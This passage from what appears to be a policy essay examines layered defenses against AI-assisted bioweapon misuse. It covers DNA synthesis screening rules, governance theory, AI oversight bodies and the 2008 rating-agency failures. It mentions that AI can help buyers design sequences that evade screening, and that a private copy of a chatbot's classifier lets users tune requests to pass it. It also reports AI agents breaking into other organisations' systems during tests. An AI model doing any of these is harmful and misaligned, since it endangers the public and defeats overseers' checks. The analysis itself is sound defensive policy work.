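The Biden administration's 2024 framework made this advice a condition of federal funding. Researchers with federal grants could buy only from suppliers that declared they were screening, but no one had to verify the declaration. Suppliers could also choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The framework's first stage was due to begin in April 2025 and its second, with the 50-nucleotide check, in October 2026.

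President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required NIST, the federal standards institute, to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to stress-test the screening system. Neither had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2025 Trump signed an order giving the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The office missed that deadline by 15 months. Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still hadn't published its promised guidance eleven days before the old framework's second stage was due to begin.

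So one change of president interrupted the writing of standards, the plans for testing and the framework itself. One chief executive can create the same kind of common cause of failure inside an AI company. But the DNA synthesis companies' own screening continued, because it had never depended on a presidential order. In this case, having both a private and a public institution support screening preserved some of the protection.

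### What NSTM-6 requires

NSTM-6, the policy of November 5, 2026, replaces suppliers' declarations with outside verification. According to NTI, anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a NIST-verified screener, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions.

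Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier will no longer be able to keep a flagged order secret to avoid losing the sale.

The duties take effect in stages and apply in full from October 2027. A grantee who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

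Buyers without federal funds remain outside the policy. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded organizations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* similarly estimates that about 25% of research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Most suppliers therefore have a strong reason to seek certification. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and Carr would benefit from finding one.

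Biosecurity experts told the journal *Science* that they welcomed the policy but saw other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about orders too short for the rule to cover, especially when a buyer spreads them across suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't reach the many benchtop machines already in use, and that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen. Drew Endy of Stanford considered verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

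### Two bills and two foreign rules

Congress could extend screening to private buyers. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The bill would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, a blog post hostile to the bill, quotes maximum penalties of $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organizations.

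H.R. 10197 is a separate bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. Neither bill had passed by November 12, 2026, when NTI urged the sponsors to combine them and try to get them enacted early in the next Congress. That Congress begins in January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Rule | Who is bound | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
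| NSTM-6 (United States) | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and through them their suppliers | Loss of federal funding | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 |
| S. 3741 (United States) | All suppliers selling to American customers | Fines | Not passed by mid-November 2026 |
| Screening guidance (United Kingdom) | Nobody, though it addresses all suppliers and users | None | Published October 2024 |
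| Biotech Act (European Union) | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |

The British guidance covers much of the same material as the 2023 American guidance, but research funding isn't conditional on following it. The European proposal is stricter than NSTM-6 because it would apply regardless of who funds the research, although each member state would enforce it separately.

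American rules also affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins estimates that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Foreign suppliers that want those customers would have to meet American rules, so mandatory screening in the United States might cover roughly half of global orders. Carr could still order from a foreign supplier that doesn't follow those rules, if he could arrange for it to ship to him.

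### Why AI executives asked for screening

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the open letter of June 2026, as did Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The biotechnology magazine GEN reprints the text in *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories concede that the evidence about current threats is "genuinely mixed", but they point out that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Lack of knowledge has held back would-be attackers, and the signatories expect it to matter less and less. They want suppliers to keep records as well as screen orders, so that investigators can trace an order that got through.

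If public safety is their motive, these executives want a safeguard they can't build themselves. A DNA company can refuse Carr's order even if a rival developer or a downloaded model gave him the advice. A careful developer might therefore protect the public more by helping to make screening mandatory than by making its own refusals slightly stricter.

Some evidence supports the less generous reading, that AI companies prefer duties that fall on others. None of the letter's requests apply to AI developers, while Gammack writes from experience that screening delays a DNA company's orders and sometimes means turning away revenue. If Carr succeeded after a mandate took effect, the company that sold him the DNA would share the blame.

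The DNA companies' support for a mandate counts against this reading, but it is partly self-interested, since binding rules would protect careful firms from competitors that skip screening. Hopkins warns that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and could use regulation to protect their position. Free software reduces that advantage, but firms still have to pay experts to review alarms.

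Both readings may be partly true, and neither determines whether screening works. The burden-shifting reading would be more convincing if AI companies cited mandatory screening as a reason not to have duties of their own. The letter doesn't make that argument, and it presents screening as worthwhile whatever one thinks about AI.

### How independent is the DNA layer?

By most tests of institutional independence, an AI developer and a DNA company are about as separate as two layers of defense can be. The weak point is that AI can help people get past DNA screening. Gammack warns that conventional screening works best on threats that resemble known ones, and that AI can design sequences that don't. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that AI agents' current abilities may make many screening protocols inadequate without further repairs. They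 work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that campaigns for screening, so they have little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

This makes the two layers fail together even though they have different owners. A model that agrees to help Carr with his project may also help him with the order. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI layer misses 10% of harmful attempts, and the DNA layer also misses 10% unless a model has helped the buyer, in which case it misses 30%. Then 3% of attempts get past both layers, three times what the product rule predicts. Developers can reduce the dependence by training models to refuse to help buyers evade screening, and suppliers can reduce it by improving their software.

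DNA companies also share weaknesses. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) found that screening tools from different suppliers had a common weakness to sequences redesigned by AI, and a coordinated repair followed.

Separate companies had thus built tools that failed on the same inputs, much as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The repair, however, counts in favor of close ties between institutions. James Diggans, the chair of the consortium's board, co-wrote the study, as did Tessa Alexanian, who had worked on the Common Mechanism and joined Sentinel Bio in November 2026. People in such a small community can easily share a mistaken belief, but they also know whom to contact when they discover it.

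None of this evidence measures how many attackers screening has stopped. The public record describes policies, tools and tests, and people deterred by screening leave no trace in it. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 suggest how much remains to be done. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

It also aims to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. If 80% of suppliers screened perfectly, attackers who chose a supplier at random would fail 80% of the time, but those who knew which suppliers didn't screen would never fail. NSTM-6 makes this uncertainty harder to preserve because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone with that information can look for uncertified ones.

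### One list for everyone

For most of this history, the government declined to tell suppliers exactly which sequences were dangerous. In 2010 it said a reliable database wasn't yet technically feasible. By 2020, according to Epstein and colleagues, companies and scientists were complaining that the lack of an official list had made screening inconsistent. NSTM-6 assigns NIST to maintain both a list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them. NIST can still approve several screeners, but they will all use the same definition of what to look for.

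A single definition raises the standard of the weakest certified suppliers. An omission in it affects all of them, but Carr then gains nothing by trying another supplier. Suppose instead that ten suppliers each missed 10% of harmful orders independently. A buyer who tried all ten would have about a 65% chance of getting a harmful order through, so a shared method would have to miss more than about 65% of harmful orders to do worse against that buyer.

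An attacker who knows of a gap in the official list is more dangerous, because he can get past every supplier that uses it. But different lists wouldn't stop him either if he could find one supplier whose list had a gap. Diversity would protect the public much better if each order had to pass two screeners that worked differently. Because free screening software is available, the main drawback would be the extra false alarms.

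Using different screening methods also helps find mistakes, because a disagreement between screeners can alert people to a sequence that one of them missed. Hopkins prefers standards based on what a screener can detect over standards based on a fixed list, partly because AI may make lists obsolete. NIST could follow this advice by testing screeners on sequences their makers haven't seen and letting each firm decide how to find them. The official list would then be a minimum, and a firm that caught more than the list required would show NIST what to add.

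How quickly NIST corrects the list matters as much as how good the list is at the start. A correction to a central list can reach every certified supplier at once, whereas separate lists have to be corrected one by one. But if NIST is slow to make a correction, all the suppliers have to wait for it. NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding", and a future president can revise the arrangement, as Trump did with Biden's.

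Somebody also needs to check NIST, which will write the standards, maintain the list and test the screeners. NTI recommends that the Commerce Department write the binding rules while NIST does the testing, but NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Outside researchers would be more independent, but they would need a way to test the official method without publishing its gaps.

The list would be a more serious common cause of failure if AI developers also used it to decide which biological requests their models should refuse. Carr could then get a sequence missing from the list past both the chatbot and the DNA company.

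## Can overlapping authorities work without one body in charge?

American cities once faced a similar choice between one central office and many separate ones. In the 1950s, a metropolitan area often had many towns and agencies with overlapping duties. Reformers called this "organized chaos" and wanted to merge them into larger units. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) defended this arrangement and called the single dominant government that reformers wanted "Gargantua".

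They called such areas polycentric, meaning that they had many formally independent centers of decision-making. These centers formed a working system only if they took each other into account, for instance by competing, signing contracts, cooperating or using a central mechanism to settle disputes. Polycentric governance can therefore include a court or legislature that binds everyone. Vincent Ostrom explained a decade later, in *Polycentricity*, that the idea concerned governments, so applying it to AI developers and DNA companies stretches it.

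By this definition, the defenses against Carr have many centers but barely form a system, because the developer and the DNA company have no contract with each other and no common body decides which of them should have caught him.

### What overlap is supposed to achieve

Supporters of polycentric governance expect local officials to notice problems sooner than a distant ministry would. They also expect authorities that try different rules to learn from each other's results, and interdependent neighbors to monitor each other. If one authority makes a mistake, they expect the damage to stay mostly within its area.

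Only some of this applies to AI misuse. A DNA company probably knows its customers better than a ministry would. But authorities can't easily learn from each other's rules when nobody can count the attacks those rules prevented, and a pathogen released in one country may spread to all the others.

Residents of a metropolitan area can also discipline a bad local government by moving to the next town. This works because the people who move live with the results of their choice. But an AI developer that moves to a country with looser rules leaves most of the risk to other people.

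### Police departments, groundwater and irrigation

The best-known evidence for polycentric governance comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. In the 1970s, reformers wanted to merge small police departments because they believed large ones were more efficient. Ostrom and her colleagues compared similar neighborhoods served by different police departments in the Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis areas, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. On several measures of performance, the researchers found no case in which a large centralized department did better than smaller ones.

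Her team also studied policing in 80 metropolitan areas. Areas with many departments were more efficient at services that officers provide directly to residents, while areas with few producers were more efficient at supporting services, such as radio communication and crime laboratories. In misuse defense, this would favor letting each DNA company question its own customers while a few shared laboratories test the screening software.

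The police studies are weaker evidence for layering defenses, because two departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents. The small departments mostly divided up territory rather than backing each other up. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) also questions a policy lesson that people drew from this work. It reports that community policing has been generally ineffective since police forces widely adopted it, and attributes this to strategic interplay between federal, state and local law enforcement. Several levels of government can therefore get in each other's way even if small departments perform well on their own.

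Ostrom's work on shared resources is closer to the problem of coordinating gatekeepers. On the California coast, public and private water producers pumped so much groundwater that seawater was entering their common basin. They met monthly in a private association, faced each other in court, and asked the legislature and the voters for a special district to replenish the basin. No producer was in charge of the others, but they could turn to courts and a legislature with power over all of them, while rival AI developers in different countries have no such court.

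Researchers built a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. Systems run by farmers tended to be in better repair, produce more rice and distribute water more evenly than those run by the government. The farmers met regularly, made their own rules, appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers.

Laboratory experiments suggest why this works. In one series, each of eight participants divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a common pool that paid everyone less when overused. Participants who could not talk to each other overused the pool even more than game theory predicted. Talking helped a great deal, even though nobody could enforce a promise. Groups that talked and also chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the highest possible return after fines.

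Badly enforced rules from outside can be worse than no rules. In a field experiment in Colombia, villagers played a similar game about harvesting from a forest. Some were under an official limit, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. They harvested more than villagers who had no limit but could talk to each other.

### Do Ostrom's conditions hold for AI misuse?

Ostrom looked for specific rules shared by successful communities but found none. She then identified broader conditions that were present in long-lived systems and absent in failed ones. In a later review of more than 100 studies, about two-thirds supported these conditions.

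| Condition | Does it hold for AI misuse? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | Partly: there are few leading developers, but users can hide their identity and anyone can run a downloaded model |
| Rules fit local conditions, and costs match benefits | Poorly: DNA companies pay for screening that protects everybody |
| The people affected help make the rules | Poorly: companies have a say, but most of the people at risk do not |
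| Monitors are users or answer to them | Poorly: developers do much of their own monitoring |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated violations | For companies, perhaps, but not for attackers |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Within some countries, but not between them |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Mostly yes |
| Small institutions work within larger ones | To some extent, as with federal rules for DNA suppliers |

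The conditions fit the gatekeepers much better than the people the gatekeepers are trying to stop. Leading developers know each other, deal with the same problems for years and can damage each other's reputations. A small first penalty may encourage a careless company to improve, but it would make no sense for Carr, because his first success could cause a pandemic.

Ostrom's evidence comes from systems such as fisheries, which can survive some cheating and a few failed experiments with their rules. It is therefore of little help in judging a defense that a single failure may be enough to defeat. Recent work on AI governance, including *From Firms to Computation* (2025) and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still draws on her research on polycentric governance. Her conditions seem most useful for designing relations between developers, evaluators and regulators.

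### Who can compel AI developers to act?

By the end of 2026, several authorities had some responsibility for the same large developers:

| Authority or agreement | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Information, access for testing, safety measures, restriction or withdrawal of a model | Covers only models on the EU market |
| California | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Can fine a developer but not approve or block a release |
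| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Published safety information and reports of serious incidents | Also relies mainly on disclosure |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Nothing | Tests models by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Tests models by agreement |
| White House accord | Nothing | Voluntary |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable of these models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer could respond to an order by withdrawing a model only in Europe, much as X limited some of Grok's image editing by location.

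California's law, in effect since January 2026, normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline will be 72 hours. A developer that sells everywhere must satisfy all of these rules, so one authority may catch a problem that another has missed. But the state laws depend heavily on what the developer knows and reports, so a problem it overlooked would be missing from both reports.

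Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. She criticizes it for concentrating on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, though that focus is sensible for preventing misuse. Her stronger objection is that CAISI calls itself industry's primary point of contact in the government and that its access depends on the companies it tests.

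CAISI is part of NIST, which will also verify DNA screeners. A budget cut at NIST could therefore weaken public checks on both the AI layer and the DNA layer.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), two outside advocates, argue that these authorities can't discover what companies choose to hide. They wrote after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In their view, the public knew only because the companies had told it, and no independent institution would have found out. This is a little too strong, because a victim can act as an independent monitor, though only after the harm has begun. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

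None of these authorities routinely sees both a suspicious conversation and a suspicious DNA order. They supervise the developer's precautions, so Carr could still go undetected if the developer sees only the conversation and the DNA company sees only the order.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

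- controls on models during training and deployment, including controls on biological, chemical and cyber risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Three of the four layers are inside the company. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Testing methods can therefore differ, and so can their blind spots, but a company can also look for an undemanding auditor.

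The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Ostrom's experiments suggest that such meetings can help even when nobody can enforce a promise. But her most successful groups also fined people who broke the rules, while the accord relies on what Trump called a moral obligation. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line from the text that allows for a stricter arrangement later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

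### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a way to add outside checkers while keeping elected governments in control. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies lack the democratic authority to decide which risks the public should bear. Clark works for Anthropic, which the plan would regulate.

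Under one plan, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators but may choose which one and switch later. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors the developer and can impose fines. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licenses.

Their main example is biological weapons. The government would require each developer of a leading model to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which would attack the model to find its weaknesses. A public group of experts would decide whether each company's methods justify high confidence that skilled attackers can't use a model to make such weapons more easily. The experts would reassess the companies regularly and make the standard more precise over time.

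A government would then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. The regulators could also expose competitors that cheat.

For a developer, though, the regulators form a polyarchy, because one approval is enough. If five regulators each passed 10% of unsafe models, and their mistakes were independent, a developer that tried all five would have a 41% chance of getting an unsafe model approved. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because they would have to achieve the outcomes the government set to keep their licenses.

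That reply depends on whether the government can measure the outcome. It can count crashes by self-driving cars, but it would be reckless to wait for biological attacks before judging a regulator. The expert group would instead have to test models itself or repeat some of the regulators' work. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical staff. They also warn that the market may not be competitive if only two or three companies develop a type of AI. Their examples of failed oversight are the credit-rating agencies before 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed years of weak supervision by the American aviation regulator.

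How the government pays private regulators also affects how vigilant they are. In the game-theoretic model in *Both eyes open* (2023), paying them only for catching unsafe behavior can discourage vigilance. When regulators are vigilant, AI companies behave safely, so the regulators have nothing to catch and earn less. The model supports paying them routinely and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. In practice, the government would again need its own way to discover what they missed.

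Private regulators may also have staffing and financial ties to the companies they oversee. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects some of their experts to come from AI companies and perhaps still own shares in them. It suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would make regulators more independent, but strict limits could leave them without enough people who understand the models.

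### Voluntary verification

The nonprofit Fathom, which Freedman runs, promotes a related plan for independent verification organizations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* explains that governments would set outcome standards and license expert organizations to check AI systems against them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would gain public trust and "legal clarity", which includes some protection from lawsuits.

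According to the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, Freedman hoped that other states would copy a California bill for voluntary review panels, which could create a national policy without a federal law. One advantage that supporters of polycentric governance expect is that states will copy each other's experiments.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that verifiers would have every reason to be fast and cheap. A verifier that refused to certify a model might lose the developer to a more lenient competitor. Unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, it couldn't impose a serious penalty without giving up its own income. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better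 tests.

For a danger as serious as a pandemic, random assignment still looks like the better choice. A government could reward better tests with research grants, for instance, rather than making verifiers compete for the goodwill of the companies they check.

A more basic problem with the voluntary design is that the developer with the weakest safeguards may be the least likely to volunteer. Protection from lawsuits might attract that developer, but it would also remove a reason to be careful. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version is stronger on this point, at least in countries that adopt it.

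### Would one global authority be better?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the history of central and fragmented international institutions. One strong body can prevent authorities from undermining each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, even though these are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment that resolved the conflict. Attending one central body's meetings also costs less, which matters to poor countries and small organizations that can't send people to every meeting.

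However, central bodies are often slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Countries may also refuse to join a body with strict rules, or weaken the rules until they can accept them. Once a central body exists, a company that wants to influence policy has only one institution to lobby. But when there are many institutions, only powerful companies and countries can afford to lobby them.

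Cihon and colleagues also argue that the failure of a central institution puts many issues at risk, while a decentralized system fails completely only if all its institutions fail at once. This is a good reason to have several authorities supervise the same developer. If CAISI misses a weakness in a model, British testers may still find it.

But adding authorities weakens the defense when each one supervises different developers. Carr then needs only one regulator to fail, just as he needs only one lax firm within a layer.

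Governments and companies sometimes choose the institution that suits them best, which Cihon and colleagues call forum shopping. They don't think it is always harmful. Campaigners against landmines, for example, left a slow forum and obtained a ban through a new treaty. But a developer that shops for weak rules on biological misuse makes everyone less safe.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, by contrast, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature" and argue that only networked and distributed governance can keep up with AI. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) want to strengthen the existing group of weak international institutions, because rivalry between states makes deeper cooperation difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many people expected overlapping institutions to emerge.

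These replies are persuasive about what governments are likely to agree on soon, but they don't remove the danger from the jurisdiction with the weakest safeguards. A narrow agreement might be more realistic than a world regulator. Countries could accept the same minimum safeguards against biological misuse while keeping their own testing bodies and methods. Each testing body could then look for weaknesses that the others had missed, and a developer would gain less by moving to another country. The agreement would still need a way to deal with countries that refused to join and models already downloaded.

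Cihon and colleagues recommended watching the fragmented system before replacing it, to see whether its rules conflict, whether its institutions coordinate, and whether anyone fills the gaps. Governments could test whether gaps get filled by giving several authorities different pieces of the same simulated attack and seeing whether any of them puts the pieces together.

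## Why did financial gatekeepers fail together before 2008?

American mortgage finance in the early 2000s had at least seven kinds of gatekeeper, and they failed together even though most were separate companies with separate owners. In 2006 the rating agency Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006 later lost it.

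The gatekeeper failure before 2008 is one of the best-documented cases of separate institutions all approving the same bad thing. It isn't a case of misuse, since hardly anyone involved wanted to cause harm.

### How a mortgage became an AAA security

Lenders made mortgages and soon sold them to securities firms such as Merrill Lynch. These firms, called underwriters, pooled thousands of mortgages at a time and sold investors rights to the borrowers' payments, divided into layers called tranches. The top tranche was paid first and the bottom tranche absorbed the first losses, so the top tranche could be safe, and earn an AAA rating, even if some borrowers stopped paying.

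The lower tranches, many of which had a much weaker BBB rating, were hard to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes how securities firms solved this problem. They bought BBB tranches from many pools, put them into a new pool and divided that into tranches again, creating a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. The agencies typically gave about 80% of a CDO an AAA rating, although it consisted mostly of pieces they had rated low.

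This made sense only if the pieces were unlikely to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds ten BBB securities, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the AAA investors lose money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, they lose money about 1.3% of the time. Now suppose there is an 8% chance that a national fall in house prices makes all ten fail. Each security can still have a 10% chance of failing overall, but the AAA investors now lose money about 8% of the time. An agency could therefore have judged the risk of every BBB security correctly and still have badly underestimated the risk to the AAA investors.

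The real pools had little diversity. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that mortgage and home-equity securities made up 70% of the average CDO of this type, and pieces of other housing CDOs made up another 19%. About three-quarters of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. House prices nationwide then fell by about a third.

Each gatekeeper had a chance to stop a bad loan or at least to raise the alarm:

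| Gatekeeper | What it should have caught | Where its money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Borrowers who couldn't repay | Fees, and the sale of the loan |
| Underwriter | Bad loans and misleading sales documents | Fees on the securities it sold |
| Due-diligence firm | Loans that broke the lender's own guidelines | The underwriter |
| Rating agency | Securities likely to default | The issuer of the securities |
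| Bond insurer | Securities on which it might have to pay claims | Premiums |
| Auditor | False or misleading company accounts | The company it audited |
| Supervisor | Unsafe lending and banks with too little capital | For some, fees from the banks they supervised |

### Payment by the party being judged

In *Gatekeepers* (2006), the law professor John Coffee uses the term "gatekeepers" for professionals who lend their reputation to a company that investors have no other reason to trust. An auditor with thousands of clients should have little reason to risk its reputation to please one of them. Yet Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, whose payments of about $52 million in 2000 were a small part of Andersen's total revenue of over $9 billion.

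Coffee gave several reasons why reputation no longer restrained gatekeepers. Changes in American law during the 1990s had made them harder to sue, while they earned more and more by selling other services to the companies they were judging. The partner in charge of an audit might also depend on a single client even though the firm did not. And in a bubble, investors who are making money pay little attention to warnings, so a cautious gatekeeper gains nothing by giving them. Andersen lost its clients and collapsed in 2002, but this didn't make the rating agencies noticeably more careful.

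Before the 1970s, investors bought ratings by subscription. By 2000 the issuer of a security paid for its rating, and nearly everyone else involved in a CDO also earned more when sales rose. The combined revenue of the three largest rating agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to a 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Most of the growth came from rating complex products.

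Even a gatekeeper that did its job could fail to stop bad loans. Clayton Holdings, a large due-diligence firm, examined about 911,000 loans for underwriters between January 2006 and June 2007. It found that 28% failed to meet the guidelines, but it had no veto, and the underwriters accepted 39% of those loans anyway. The rating agencies could have made a deal unsellable by rating it poorly. Clayton's former president told the commission that he had offered them the firm's findings and that none of them had used them. He thought an agency that did so would have lost business to the others.

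Auditors and supervisors had similar ties to the firms they checked. Lehman Brothers used an accounting device that temporarily removed up to $50 billion from its balance sheet just before it reported its results. The commission found that its auditor, Ernst & Young, knew of the practice but did not challenge Lehman's failure to disclose it. Ernst & Young defended its work. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, relied on fees from the lenders it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, provided more than a tenth of the agency's income. Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender, switched to the office from another federal regulator in 2007.

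### Shopping for a rating

An underwriter who disliked one agency's opinion could go to another for only a small contract-breaking fee, according to Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), an early draft of a later article. Underwriters also had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could often tell what rating a deal would get before asking for one. They could adjust the deal until the software showed the rating they wanted. Someone who wanted to misuse a chatbot would have the same advantage if they had a private copy of its classifier.

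Most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies. This resembles the two-out-of-three committee described earlier, but a committee is little better than a single gatekeeper if its members don't judge independently. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) often disagreed about how likely assets were to default together, and about the assets' quality. Yet they typically gave AAA ratings to tranches of exactly the same size. Because the agencies were competing, each tended to adjust its result upward when the other's assumptions were more lenient, which hid their disagreement from investors.

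The evidence conflicts on whether a second rating helped. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches with one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that their issuers had shopped for a lenient agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one rating. One study counts downgrades and the other defaults, which may explain part of the disagreement. Defaults seem the better test, because the agencies decide when to downgrade.

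### The same models, data and rules

Nobody in the industry could remember a national fall in house prices as large as the one that began in 2006. The agencies, banks and insurers drew on the same decades of favorable data, and they expected good loans in one region to offset losses in another. Their models were also similar. Griffin and Tang ran a simple version of a standard model, using one agency's summary data about each CDO. Their AAA tranche sizes had a correlation of 0.82 with the agency's own output. A bank that checked a rating with a similar model would therefore probably have repeated the agency's mistakes.

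The gatekeepers also relied on each other. Wing Chau, who ran firms that managed CDOs, told the commission that the stability of ratings had lulled him and many investors into a sense of comfort. A former head of CDOs at Deutsche Bank said it wasn't his job to decide whether the agencies' models had the right assumptions. The chief executive of Citigroup said that a $40 billion position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted his attention. Sagan described this social shirking among guards, but in finance each company could point to another whose job was to check.

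Bond insurers had once been an exception, examining the mortgage securities of the 1990s because they would have to cover the losses. As CDOs became the main buyers of the riskier tranches, deals no longer needed this insurance, and the specialists who understood mortgages withdrew. Insurers such as Ambac and MBIA later guaranteed the top tranches of CDOs, relying on models that made losses look almost impossible.

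Government rules gave everyone another reason to rely on ratings. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that agencies were selling "regulatory licenses". Since the 1930s, American regulators had written ratings into their rules on what banks and other institutions could hold. Ratings also affected how much capital a bank needed, which was $4 for every $100 of ordinary mortgages but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities made from mortgages. Issuers therefore needed ratings to reach these buyers, whether or not the ratings were informative, so an agency could keep selling them after investors had stopped believing them.

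Ratings had some value at first, however. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, studied the first ones, which John Moody published in 1909, long before any rule required them. Bond yields changed in response, which suggests that investors learned something. This is compatible with Partnoy's argument, which concerns what happened after governments adopted ratings. It also suggests that a license can be dangerous because an institution that earned it by being useful then has less need to stay useful.

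### Were the gatekeepers really to blame?

The commission's majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and rejected the excuse that regulators had lacked power. For instance, the Federal Reserve could have set prudent mortgage standards but did not. Four of the ten commissioners dissented.

Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas thought the majority focused too much on American regulation. Housing bubbles had also appeared in countries such as Britain and Spain, and banks had failed under rules quite different from America's. They emphasized a worldwide credit bubble, in which cheap money made investors everywhere too willing to take risks. But their list of ten causes also included faulty ratings and the concentration of correlated risks.

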